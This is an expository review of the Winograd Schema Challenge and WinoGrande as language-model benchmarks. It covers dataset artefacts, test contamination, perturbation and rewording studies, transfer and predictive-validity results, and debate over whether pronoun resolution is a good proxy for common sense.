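The Winograd collection still contains clues after the deletions. Without the associative sentences, RoBERTa's twin score on the pronoun clause falls to exactly 25%, but with the candidates deleted it is still 34.4%. WinoGrande contains far fewer such clues, probably because AfLite removed many predictable items. Chance can move a twin score on 284 pairs by about 5 points, so only the 31.1% score is slightly higher than guessing would explain.

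RoBERTa may solve some of the reduced sentences because it saw the full versions in training. It got both trophy sentences right from both reduced versions, although "too large" suits a trophy no better than a suitcase. The researchers found the sentence on several websites, two of which were in a collection of web pages that RoBERTa's makers reportedly used for training. This one example is weak evidence, since guessing would produce the same result on about eight of the 136 pairs.

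Given full sentences, RoBERTa got 28 wrong on the Winograd collection, each from a different pair. In each of those pairs it chose the same candidate for both sentences, so its answer did not depend on the special word. On WinoGrande it got both sentences wrong in about 44 pairs, so the special word did change its answer in those pairs, but in the wrong direction.

How much artefacts helped RoBERTa also depended on how it gave its answers. When the researchers used the part of the model that predicts missing words, its twin score on full Winograd sentences was 80.9%, slightly higher than before, but it scored only 29.8% with the candidates deleted and 22.3% on the pronoun clause alone. The experiment shows that the collection has artefacts a model could use, but not that RoBERTa's high score came from them.

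Twin scoring makes less difference as accuracy rises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 94.7% of WinoGrande's test questions correctly. If it did equally well on the sentences that have twins, it must have got both sentences right in at least 89.4% of pairs.

### Testing models that have not trained on such questions

*Back to Square One* also objects to training models on tens of thousands of pronoun questions before testing their common sense. In one Winograd schema, a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel or, in the other version, styrofoam. WinoGrande's training set includes a question about which of two properties, one steel and one wooden, was harder. A model could learn from this question that steel is hard, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam. Because no training set can cover every such fact, the paper argues that a model should already have learned most of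 them from general text.

To test this, they replaced the pronoun with the correct answer and hid the special word. A model reads "because the trophy is too" and chooses between "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, six models from 2018 and 2019 got between 53% and 59% of sentences right, but only 8% to 21% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. On the Winograd collection, two models did much better. RoBERTa got 47.8% of pairs right and ALBERT, a 2019 model from Google, got 57.6%. Both still scored far above 25% when the associative sentences were removed.

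The researchers trusted WinoGrande more than a collection with known artefacts, so they concluded that the models performed no better than chance. But the low twin scores may come partly from the format. RoBERTa's figures on WinoGrande mean that it chose the same special word for both twins in about 85% of pairs. A model that gives "large" a higher probability than "small" after "too" will choose "large" for both the trophy and the suitcase, whether or not it has learned how containers work.

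The researchers anticipated this objection, arguing that their format seemed easier than the usual one because RoBERTa did better with it after training on it. That result doesn't settle whether the format is easier, because training could have removed the preference for particular words.

ALBERT got 17% of WinoGrande pairs right with no training, 53% after 2,000 questions and 64% after 16,000. The researchers took the slow gains from more training questions as a sign that large training sets are a poor way to teach common sense. They acknowledged that ALBERT's early jump could also mean the model already had some of the knowledge and only had to learn how to apply it.

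Kocijan and colleagues note that the study focused on systems trained on such questions and does not address the later success of systems without that training. GPT-3 got 88.3% on the Winograd collection in 2020 with at most a few dozen solved examples in its prompt. Current models also answer most WinoGrande questions correctly from a prompt, so the finding that models perform at chance does not apply to them. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that leaderboard scores from 2019 to 2021 show what models had learned from general text.

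### Test sentences that resemble training text

Emami and colleagues looked for sentences that a model might have learned an answer from. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", their program searched BERT's and RoBERTa's training text for sentences with "couldn't lift" followed within ten words by "was so heavy". It ranked the results with BM25, a formula search engines use to score how well a text matches a query. One result was about a man who stopped to get something but "couldn't lift it because it was so heavy".

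They then compared each model's accuracy on questions with and without such a match.

| Test set | BERT, match found | BERT, no match | RoBERTa, match found | RoBERTa, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd collection | 79.2% | 69.5% | 91.7% | 85.7% |
| DPR | 86.9% | 83.9% | 94.1% | 91.8% |
| WinoGrande, development | 59.1% | 53.7% | 55.8% | 50.6% |
| KnowRef-60K | 69.6% | 67.4% | 76.1% | 76.8% |

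In the three older sets, both models did better on questions with a match, though each gap is small enough to be due to chance. Only 21 Winograd sentences had no match for RoBERTa, so its 6-point gap amounts to about one question. On KnowRef-60K, which the researchers built to avoid overlap, BERT did 2 points better on questions with a match and RoBERTa did slightly worse. Emami and colleagues also warn that questions with matches may be easier for some other reason.

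Exact copies seemed to help less than similar sentences. RoBERTa did 2.6 points worse on the 236 Winograd sentences with the closest matches than on the rest. The researchers explain that a copy of an ambiguous sentence is as ambiguous as the original, whereas in "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy", the gender of "she" shows that it refers to Melissa. However, RoBERTa had also trained on WNLI, which includes Winograd sentences with their answers, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

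It is also debatable whether learning from similar sentences is a fault. Someone who has often read that people can't lift heavy things has learned something true about lifting, and language models have few other ways to learn it. Overlap is a problem mainly when a model can use one sentence but not the general fact behind it, and the comparison does not show whether this is the case.

### Copies of the questions

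Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, is a particular risk for the Winograd schemas because they have been on a public web page for more than a decade and many articles quote them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, compares the model's score on each full test with its score on a "clean" part, which leaves out questions that may have appeared in the training data. For most tests, the difference was negligible. The paper reports some evidence of contamination for the Winograd result and marks that score with an asterisk.

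*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports a search of four public text collections for the test items of 82 datasets. An item counted as present if one document contained its full text. About 30% of the Winograd sentences were in the Pile, and 58% were in RedPajama, a public reconstruction of the training data for Meta's first Llama models. None of the four collections contained WinoGrande's test set.

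If a model could otherwise solve 70% of the Winograd sentences, remembering the answers to the 58% that appear in RedPajama would raise its score to about 87%. One should expect at most this effect, because a model does not remember everything it has trained on, and the copies there may lack the answers.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched the Pile, another training collection and web pages gathered in early 2025 for questions from 24 widely used tests. They found notable contamination in 12 of the tests, and most of the leaked questions appeared with the correct answer. But training on a test's questions doesn't guarantee a high score. Abdou and colleagues point out that XLNet, a 2019 language model, was trained on a web collection that includes a copy of Davis's schemas. It got 64.6% on them, less than RoBERTa's 69.8%.

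Much less of WinoGrande has been copied. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) uses it as an example of a test that people wrote from scratch, to see whether such tests leak less. About 1.1% of its development questions turned up online or in web collections from 2020 to 2023. Similarly, OpenAI reported that 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 questions appeared in GPT-4's training data.

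*WinoWhat* checked most directly whether this matters. It found no development questions in the Pile and 22 (1.7%) in RedPajama, all from academic papers that quoted them as examples. Four sizes of the first Llama model did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the others. A test on so few questions could easily miss a real effect, but a model that normally gets 70% right would gain only half a percentage point by remembering all 22 answers.

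KnowRef's design makes leakage from Wikipedia almost inevitable. Outsiders cannot repeat these searches for most current models, because the companies that make them do not publish the training text. WinoGrande's development questions and its 40,000 training questions are public along with their answers, and *WinoWhat* raises the possibility that companies have used such material to teach their models to follow instructions. The unpublished answers to WinoGrande's test questions are therefore its best protection. Contamination is so likely for the original Winograd collection that a high score from a current model is weak evidence of any ability.

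### Seven small changes to the Winograd sentences

A model that has understood a sentence should give the same answer after a change that doesn't affect its meaning. Abdou and colleagues applied up to seven such changes to each of the 285 sentences in the longer version of the Winograd collection. They changed the tense, the number of people or things, or the gender of the names. They also put sentences into the passive, inserted a relative clause or an adverb, and replaced names or nouns with others. For example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" became "The theory was explained by Sid to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where "he" still refers to Sid.

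Three online workers answered each sentence, and the researchers used the majority answer. They also measured stability, the share of answers that stayed the same after a change.

| Who answered | Original sentences | Changed sentences, average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 64.3% | 79.3% |
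| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa changed their answers three to four times as often as people did when the sentences were altered. Their accuracy fell by only a few points, because many of the changed answers went from wrong to right. Replacing names or changing their gender affected the models most. RoBERTa scored 53.6% on the sentences with names of the other gender. People had more trouble with passives and relative clauses, which make a sentence harder to read.

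BERT's answers also depended little on the special word. In one schema, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her because "she" always has good luck, or always wears a red turban. BERT chose Alice by a wide margin in both versions, though "she" is Jade in the second. When the researchers hid the special word, BERT chose the second candidate much more often than the first.

The changes show that many of the untrained models' answers depended on wording, though the drop in accuracy suggests that the original scores were only slightly too high. RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande was as stable as people, and most of the gain in stability came from the first 2,558 training questions. It did worst on the passive and on relative clauses, which are both rare in WinoGrande. Abdou and colleagues left open whether this training improved the model's reasoning, since people are stable without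 practising on such questions.

### WinoWhat

*WinoWhat* applies the same idea to WinoGrande but changes the questions more. Researchers at the University of Antwerp reworded each of the 1,267 development questions to put the blank at the end. The question about a door and a window, for example, could become "The door opened louder than the window because there was less grease on the hinges of the _".

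Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each suggested a new version of every question. The researchers chose the best version of each question and corrected 433 of them by hand. They dropped 82 questions that broke the rules for Winograd schemas or contained grammatical errors, and left another 22 out of the experiments because one annotator had doubts. Three annotators then checked 100 of the reworded sentences, and all three accepted 85.

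Ten models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families all did worse on the reworded questions. So did Llama 1 and Pythia, which were added because public versions of their training data exist.

| Model | WinoGrande | WinoWhat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 1 65B | 77% | 67% |
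| Pythia 1B | 54% | 53% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% |

The researchers concluded that WinoGrande overstates how well language models reason, but they had changed the scoring method as well as the wording. The original questions were scored with partial scoring, which needs words after the blank. The reworded questions end with the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. As in full scoring, a model's general preference for one name or noun can then affect its answer. The new method also puts long candidates at a disadvantage, because it adds up the log-probabilities of a candidate's tokens.

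The researchers prefer the new method because it directly measures which candidate the model expects, and they suggest that the change of method may explain part of the drop. Scoring both versions with the same method would separate the effect of the method from that of the new version. Differences in testing can be large enough to matter. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original questions in this study, while Google reported 83.7% for it.

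Memorised copies cannot explain the drop on WinoGrande. Pythia's training data contained none of the development questions, yet larger Pythia models showed larger drops. The researchers also reworded 100 of WinoGrande's test questions, whose answers are unpublished, and 100 sentences from the Winograd collection. The average drop across the ten Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT models was 9 points on WinoGrande's development questions, 9 points on its test questions and 24 points on the Winograd sentences.

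The scoring changed in the same way for all three sets, so it doesn't explain why scores fell 15 points further on the Winograd sentences. A plausible explanation is that the models had memorised the original sentences. They also started from higher scores on that set, so they could fall further before reaching the level of guessing.

Later tests by the same group included newer open models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared four common-sense tests with reworked versions of each, using 23 models. Of the reworked versions, only WinoWhat ranked the models noticeably differently from the original. It may measure a different ability, or it may be more sensitive to how a model handles names at the end of a sentence.

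The best available check on stronger models is the human translation of WinoGrande's test questions into Estonian, on which five commercial models scored within half a point of their English average. Translation replaces every word except the names, so models that relied on English phrasing or memorised English copies should have lost much more. But translation preserves associations between ideas, such as the one between anxiety and terrible nerves.

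## What a high score shows about a language model

Language models passed 90% on the original Winograd collection in November 2019 and on WinoGrande by 2021. Later scores come from different kinds of test, so they do not form a single upward trend. In the table below, the scores up to 2021 come from Kocijan and colleagues, and the 2022 score comes from *ST-MoE* (2022), a Google paper on a model with 269 billion parameters. Ojastu and colleagues measured the 2025 score for their Estonian study. The last row comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

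| Date | Model | Preparation | Original collection | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Trained on about 40,000 WinoGrande questions | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Answered from a prompt, with solved examples only for WinoGrande | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | UNICORN | Trained on WinoGrande and five other commonsense sets | – | 91.2% |
| 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | Trained on WinoGrande | – | 96.1% |
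| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answered from a prompt | – | 94.7% |
| 2026 | Five large open base models | Five solved examples in the prompt | – | 79.3% to 85.2% |

The lower scores since 2022 do not mean that models have become worse. ST-MoE-32B had trained on WinoGrande questions, while the models in the last row saw only five solved ones. They are also base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Two very different systems can get nearly the same score. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the lowest-scoring of the five models, scored 79.3%, almost exactly what RoBERTa scored in 2019, although RoBERTa could fill in missing words but not write a paragraph.

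The same model's score can also depend on the metric. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) gives 86.6% for WinoGrande rather than 91.2% because it reports a learning-curve score that combines a model's accuracy after training on smaller and larger amounts of data.

The companies with the strongest models now seldom report WinoGrande scores. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official announcements and reports. WinoGrande is not on the list, and the only test of common sense or logic is HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The list is incomplete, since OpenAI published a WinoGrande score for GPT-4 in 2023. But it is consistent with Deveci and Ataman's finding that all three companies tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it.

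WinoGrande is now used mainly in reports on open base models. NVIDIA's April report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), still lists it as a "general reasoning" benchmark. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, October 2026), a report on two small models that one researcher built alone, gives scores of about 61% to 71% for small open base models.

People cite a high score as evidence that a model can resolve pronouns like those in the benchmark, that it uses commonsense knowledge to do so, or that it has common sense in general. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. A label like "general reasoning" is much broader than what the questions test.

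### Resolving a pronoun and knowing why

The claim that a high-scoring model can resolve pronouns is the easiest to support. The answers to WinoGrande's test questions are unpublished, so a model that gets nearly 95% of them right can clearly choose between two named candidates in a short English sentence. A high score doesn't show that the model can handle pronouns whose antecedent is only implied, because these benchmarks leave them out.

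It is harder to tell whether a model uses commonsense knowledge, because its answer shows only which candidate it chose. In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, who helped run the 2016 contest, suggested that programs should also explain their answers. The organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark an explanation.

Other researchers later built sets of explanations for the answers. WinoWhy and WinoLogic cover the 273 sentences of the Winograd collection, and E-WinoGrande covers a small part of WinoGrande. Crowd workers wrote the explanations for WinoWhy and E-WinoGrande, so some may leave out a necessary step. WinoLogic works out each answer in formal logic first and then puts the steps into ordinary English. Kocijan and colleagues reported in 2022 that models that gave the right answer often could not produce the right explanation, or even pick it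 from a list.

This finding dates from 2022 and provides little evidence about current models, which routinely explain their answers. It was also weaker evidence than it looks, because people resolve these pronouns automatically, often before they notice any ambiguity. Someone who cannot say why the trophy is too big may still have used what they know about suitcases. A good explanation doesn't show that a model used such knowledge either, because the model can construct one after choosing its answer by other means.

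A low score is just as hard to interpret. Kocijan and colleagues describe a 2019 program by Arpit Sharma that applied explicit rules of reasoning to explicit knowledge. When a person translated the 285 sentences into a formal notation and supplied the background facts, the program solved 84.2% of them. When software translated them, the program solved fewer than half. The program reasoned the same way both times, so its score depended on the quality of the translation.

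### The 2019 transfer results

A model with general common sense should do well on other tasks that need it. Sakaguchi and colleagues ran the first large test of this with WinoGrande. They trained one copy of RoBERTa on WinoGrande and another on Rahman and Ng's student-written pairs, then tested both on other sets of pronoun questions without further training.

| Test set | Trained on the students' pairs | Trained on WinoGrande | People |
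|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd collection, 273 questions | 83.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% or 96.5% |
| PDP, 80 questions | 86.3% | 87.5% | 90.9% or 92.5% |
| KnowRef, 1,269 questions | 84.2% | 85.6% | 92.0% |

Training on WinoGrande gave a better result than training on the students' set each time, but the gains were uneven. It added 19 correct answers on the original collection, one on PDP, and about 18 out of 1,269 on KnowRef, where the difference is within the margin of error. The gains outside the original collection are modest, given that WinoGrande has more than 20 times as many questions as the students' set.

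The comparison also lacks a copy of RoBERTa with no pronoun training. In tests by Abdou and colleagues, such a copy scored nearly 19 points lower on the Winograd collection than one trained on WinoGrande. Most of the benefit on that collection may therefore come from training on pronoun questions of any kind.

RoBERTa was also tested on COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), which asks about causes and effects and has no ambiguous pronouns to resolve. An invented example in the same style is "The pavement was wet. What was the cause?", with the options "It had rained overnight" and "The shops had closed". RoBERTa scored 86.4% after training on 400 COPA questions, 84.4% after training on WinoGrande alone, and 90.6% after training on WinoGrande and then COPA, compared with 99% for people.

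Sakaguchi and colleagues considered this gain important because the two tasks are different, and concluded that WinoGrande could teach a model commonsense knowledge that transfers to other tasks. But the tasks are more alike than that suggests, since both offer two options and many WinoGrande sentences join an event to its cause with "because". Sakaguchi and colleagues also could not reproduce RoBERTa's COPA score from a public leaderboard, so their baseline of 86.4% may be too low and the gain of about 4 points too large.

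Sakaguchi and colleagues also suggested that all of these gains might arise because the older sets contain the same accidental patterns as WinoGrande, such as favourable words tending to go with other favourable words. A model that learned those patterns from 40,000 questions would do better on every set that shared them, and its scores would overstate its common sense. They left it to later research to find out how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from shared bias.

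Evidence from the same period supports both explanations. RoBERTa learned almost nothing useful from the WinoGrande items that the filter kept, so whatever it transferred must have come mainly from the predictable ones, which fits the shared-bias explanation. But RoBERTa did as well on the Winograd sentences that word association can't solve as on the whole collection, and changes of wording hardly affected its answers. If it was using shared patterns, they were not the simple word associations that people had worried about.

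UNICORN was trained on six sets of commonsense questions, including WinoGrande, then trained further and tested on each of two outside sets. It scored 94.0% on CycIC and 79.3% on CommonsenseQA, the best results on both at the time. Because the original training also covered everyday events, social situations and physical objects, the results do not show what the pronoun questions contributed.

Tests of common sense sometimes rank the same models differently. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares five models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. NVIDIA's model came second on HellaSwag, with 90.5%, and last on WinoGrande, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came third on HellaSwag and first on WinoGrande. The HellaSwag scores lie within about 2 points of each other, and five models are too few to measure how closely the tests' rankings match.

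### Do commonsense scores predict other abilities?

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans checked this for WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA, which asks how to use everyday objects. They also included a revised version of each test, which for WinoGrande was their group's own WinoWhat.

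They tested 23 models whose weights are public, from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT. The smallest had 1 billion parameters and the largest 72 billion. Each model also did eight other tasks that depend on things people usually leave unsaid:

- **Social:** recognising a speaker's emotion (CEI), identifying types of sarcasm (SARC7), and false beliefs, such as where someone will look for an object that moved while they were away.
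- **Conversational:** recognising an indirect request, what a speaker implies, and what a sentence takes for granted.
- **Events and objects:** the timing of events in a dialogue (TimeDial), and whether a sequence of physical actions is possible (TRIP).

For comparison, Gevers and Daelemans also tested the models on grammar, on university mathematics and logic, and on graduate-level science. If these three tests predicted performance on the eight tasks as well as the commonsense tests did, the commonsense tests would be measuring little more than a model's overall ability.

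They ranked the 23 models on each test and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings, *n* is the number of models, and no models tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

WinoGrande's correlation with the false-belief task was 0.883, and WinoWhat's was 0.351. With 23 models, 0.883 means that a model's places in the two rankings typically differ by about three, and 0.351 means that they differ by seven or eight. Unrelated rankings would typically differ by about nine. (These are root-mean-square differences, worked out from the formula.)

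The clearest difference Gevers and Daelemans found between an original test and its revision was that WinoWhat, the revision of WinoGrande, was worse at predicting the one task that WinoGrande predicted well. WinoWhat also ranked the models differently. The other three revisions ranked the models much as the originals did and predicted the eight tasks no better. Removing flaws from a test therefore does not necessarily make its scores more useful.

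Scores on the four commonsense tests predicted performance on few of the tasks. Most of the significant positive correlations were with false beliefs and TRIP, and some were with sarcasm. For CEI, indirect requests, TimeDial and what a sentence takes for granted, no positive correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For what a speaker implies, several correlations were significantly negative by one of the two measures of success, so by that measure models that did better on the commonsense tests tended to do worse at recognizing what a speaker implies.

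Using WinoGrande to choose a model for one of these tasks would often lead to a bad choice. Across the eight tasks, a model's WinoGrande rank differed from its task rank by 5.7 places on average, compared with about 7.7 for unrelated rankings. Usually only about one of the top three models on WinoGrande was also among the top three on a given task.

Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether models' rankings on the commonsense tests still correlated with their rankings on the tasks after controlling for model size, model family and scores on the three comparison tests. None of these correlations was significant after correction, so the study gives no firm evidence that the commonsense tests measure anything beyond general ability.

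It is not firm evidence of the opposite either. Some of the controlled correlations were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP, but 23 models are very few for this method. Telling six families apart takes five variables, even before size and the comparison scores are added. That leaves so little data that only a very strong relationship would be significant.

Another analysis was more favorable to the commonsense tests. Gevers and Daelemans predicted the scores of each family in turn, using a statistical model fitted to the other five. They measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative for anything worse. For false beliefs, *R*² was −0.28 when they used only size and the comparison tests, and 0.48 when they added the commonsense scores. For TRIP it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For CEI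 and sarcasm it was negative whichever predictors they used.

These predictions used all the commonsense tests together, so they do not show how much WinoGrande contributed. The comparison tests may also be a poor measure of general ability. Many of the smaller models were probably close to guessing on graduate-level science, so differences between their scores there would mostly reflect chance.

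Gevers and Daelemans also checked whether the tests measure the kinds of common sense their makers claim. If so, Social IQA scores should best predict performance on social tasks, and HellaSwag and Physical IQA scores should best predict performance on tasks about events and objects. Overall, the correlations were weaker when the test and the task covered the same subject than when they covered different ones.

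Some of the study's tasks are also tiny, with 31 questions for CEI, 60 for TimeDial and about 64 for indirect requests, so the rankings based on them are partly noise. That alone would lower the correlations. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, so no model could reason step by step first, as users now let models do.

The models date from 2022 to 2024, and none was as strong as the best models of late 2026. The Pythia and OPT models were base models, while the others were trained to follow instructions, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between older and newer models. If every model in a comparison scores about 95% on WinoGrande, the scores cannot predict which will do better on anything else, even if all of them have excellent common sense.

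### Was the test a poor proxy?

Kocijan and colleagues include two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper on the challenge. They wanted a test that people would find easy, that anyone could mark and that would measure common sense, but concluded that they had achieved only the first two. They had used the schemas as an easy stand-in for a harder problem, without ever making a solid argument that solving one would mean solving the other.

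As early as February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, emailed Ernest Davis to predict that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no progress on understanding. He admired Winograd's sentence but called it "just one type of example among thousands of types". He also expected a prize to attract engineers looking for tricks rather than people who wanted to study the deeper problem.

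In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's creators whether success on the schemas alone would convince them that a program was intelligent. Two months later Ed Hovy, a researcher on language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the schemas. Vid Kocijan and colleagues say Hovy was right. Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his co-authors built the first system to do much better than chance, which reached 72.5% in May 2019.

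Kocijan and colleagues think the original argument, that resolving these pronouns requires common sense, failed because it assumed that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. People use common sense to resolve these pronouns, but there may be other ways to do it. Kocijan and colleagues call this a mistake about methods, separate from the mistake of relying on a proxy.

Kocijan and colleagues illustrated what they think is missing with the fact that something that does not fit into a container will not fit into a smaller one. A person can use this fact to understand the trophy sentence, load a van, follow a film in which someone packs a case, or cut an article to the right length. A model trained on pronoun questions might use it only to resolve pronouns. They doubted that any collection of short questions of one kind could show whether a system can use such facts widely or only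 on those questions, because people can always train a system on similar ones.

They suggested larger tasks that are harder to grade, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They also pointed to chess and Go, where computers beat the best players without becoming intelligent in other ways. Most people play neither game well, so nobody had thought such skill essential to intelligence. They were more surprised when computers solved the schemas, because nearly everyone can resolve pronouns.

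The argument applies best to the systems of 2019 to 2021, which researchers had trained on thousands of pronoun questions. When Kocijan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that common sense remained a major unsolved problem, they cited nonsensical answers from language models, mistakes in speech transcription, and robots with little grasp of their surroundings. One of their examples was GPT-3's failure on a children's-story problem from 1972. These examples fairly described the technology of the time, but they are not evidence about the models of late 2026. As better tests, they proposed tasks such as answering questions about long documents and following unfamiliar written instructions, which are now among the most common uses of language models.

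The best argument that a high score shows commonsense knowledge comes from general-purpose models that answer WinoGrande questions from a prompt. These models were not trained specifically on pronoun questions, although some may have been among their training texts. They also have to answer new questions on many subjects, and it is hard to see how they could do that without having learned something about containers, apologies and heavy objects. Learning these facts from regularities in text does not make them less true or useful. Kocijan and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that the evidence against specially trained systems does not cover models without such training, and that a model that solves the existing schemas may well solve schemas on other subjects too.

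Defenders can also ask how anyone would know that common sense has not improved. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that UNICORN had reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", but they gave only examples of failure, not a measurement of progress. If people call every test a poor proxy as soon as a machine passes it, no result could count in a machine's favour. This complaint does not apply to Hofstadter, who made his prediction eight years before any system did well.

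Much of this disagreement depends on whether common sense is one ability or many. If it is one ability, a good test of any part should also give some evidence about the rest. The results of Gevers and Daelemans better fit the view that it is a loose collection of abilities, since scores that predicted performance on false-belief tasks well barely predicted performance on sarcasm or emotion tasks. A high WinoGrande score would then be evidence of some common sense, but would not show how much a model has of the other kinds.

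### Whose common sense?

The answer to a question can also be obvious only to people who live in certain places. In one of the original schemas, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened, and "he" is very hurt (or ungrateful). A reader has to know that paying for college is a large and generous gift. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the schema might not work as well where college is nearly free.

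Crowd workers wrote WinoGrande's questions and other workers on the same website checked them, so the checks will not reveal an assumption that both groups share. Agreement among three workers shows that an answer is obvious to people like them, which is narrower than showing that it is common sense.

Johnson (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney. She argues that a benchmark helps to shape what people take a model to be, and that fixed tests risk treating one culture's outlook as the standard. She proposes comparing a model's answers with the whole range of answers that people in different countries give, rather than with a single correct one. Her main example is a set of survey questions about values, on which people disagree. The argument is weaker for questions that have the same answer everywhere, such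 as whether a trophy fits in a suitcase.

When translators put WinoGrande into eight African languages, OpenAI's models did only slightly better on the questions that suited local speakers. The difference would also be small if the models had learned the cultural assumptions of the people who wrote the questions. A model that has learned that the song "Sandstorm" is not jazz can correctly answer a question that depends on this fact in any language, even if most speakers of that language have never heard the song.
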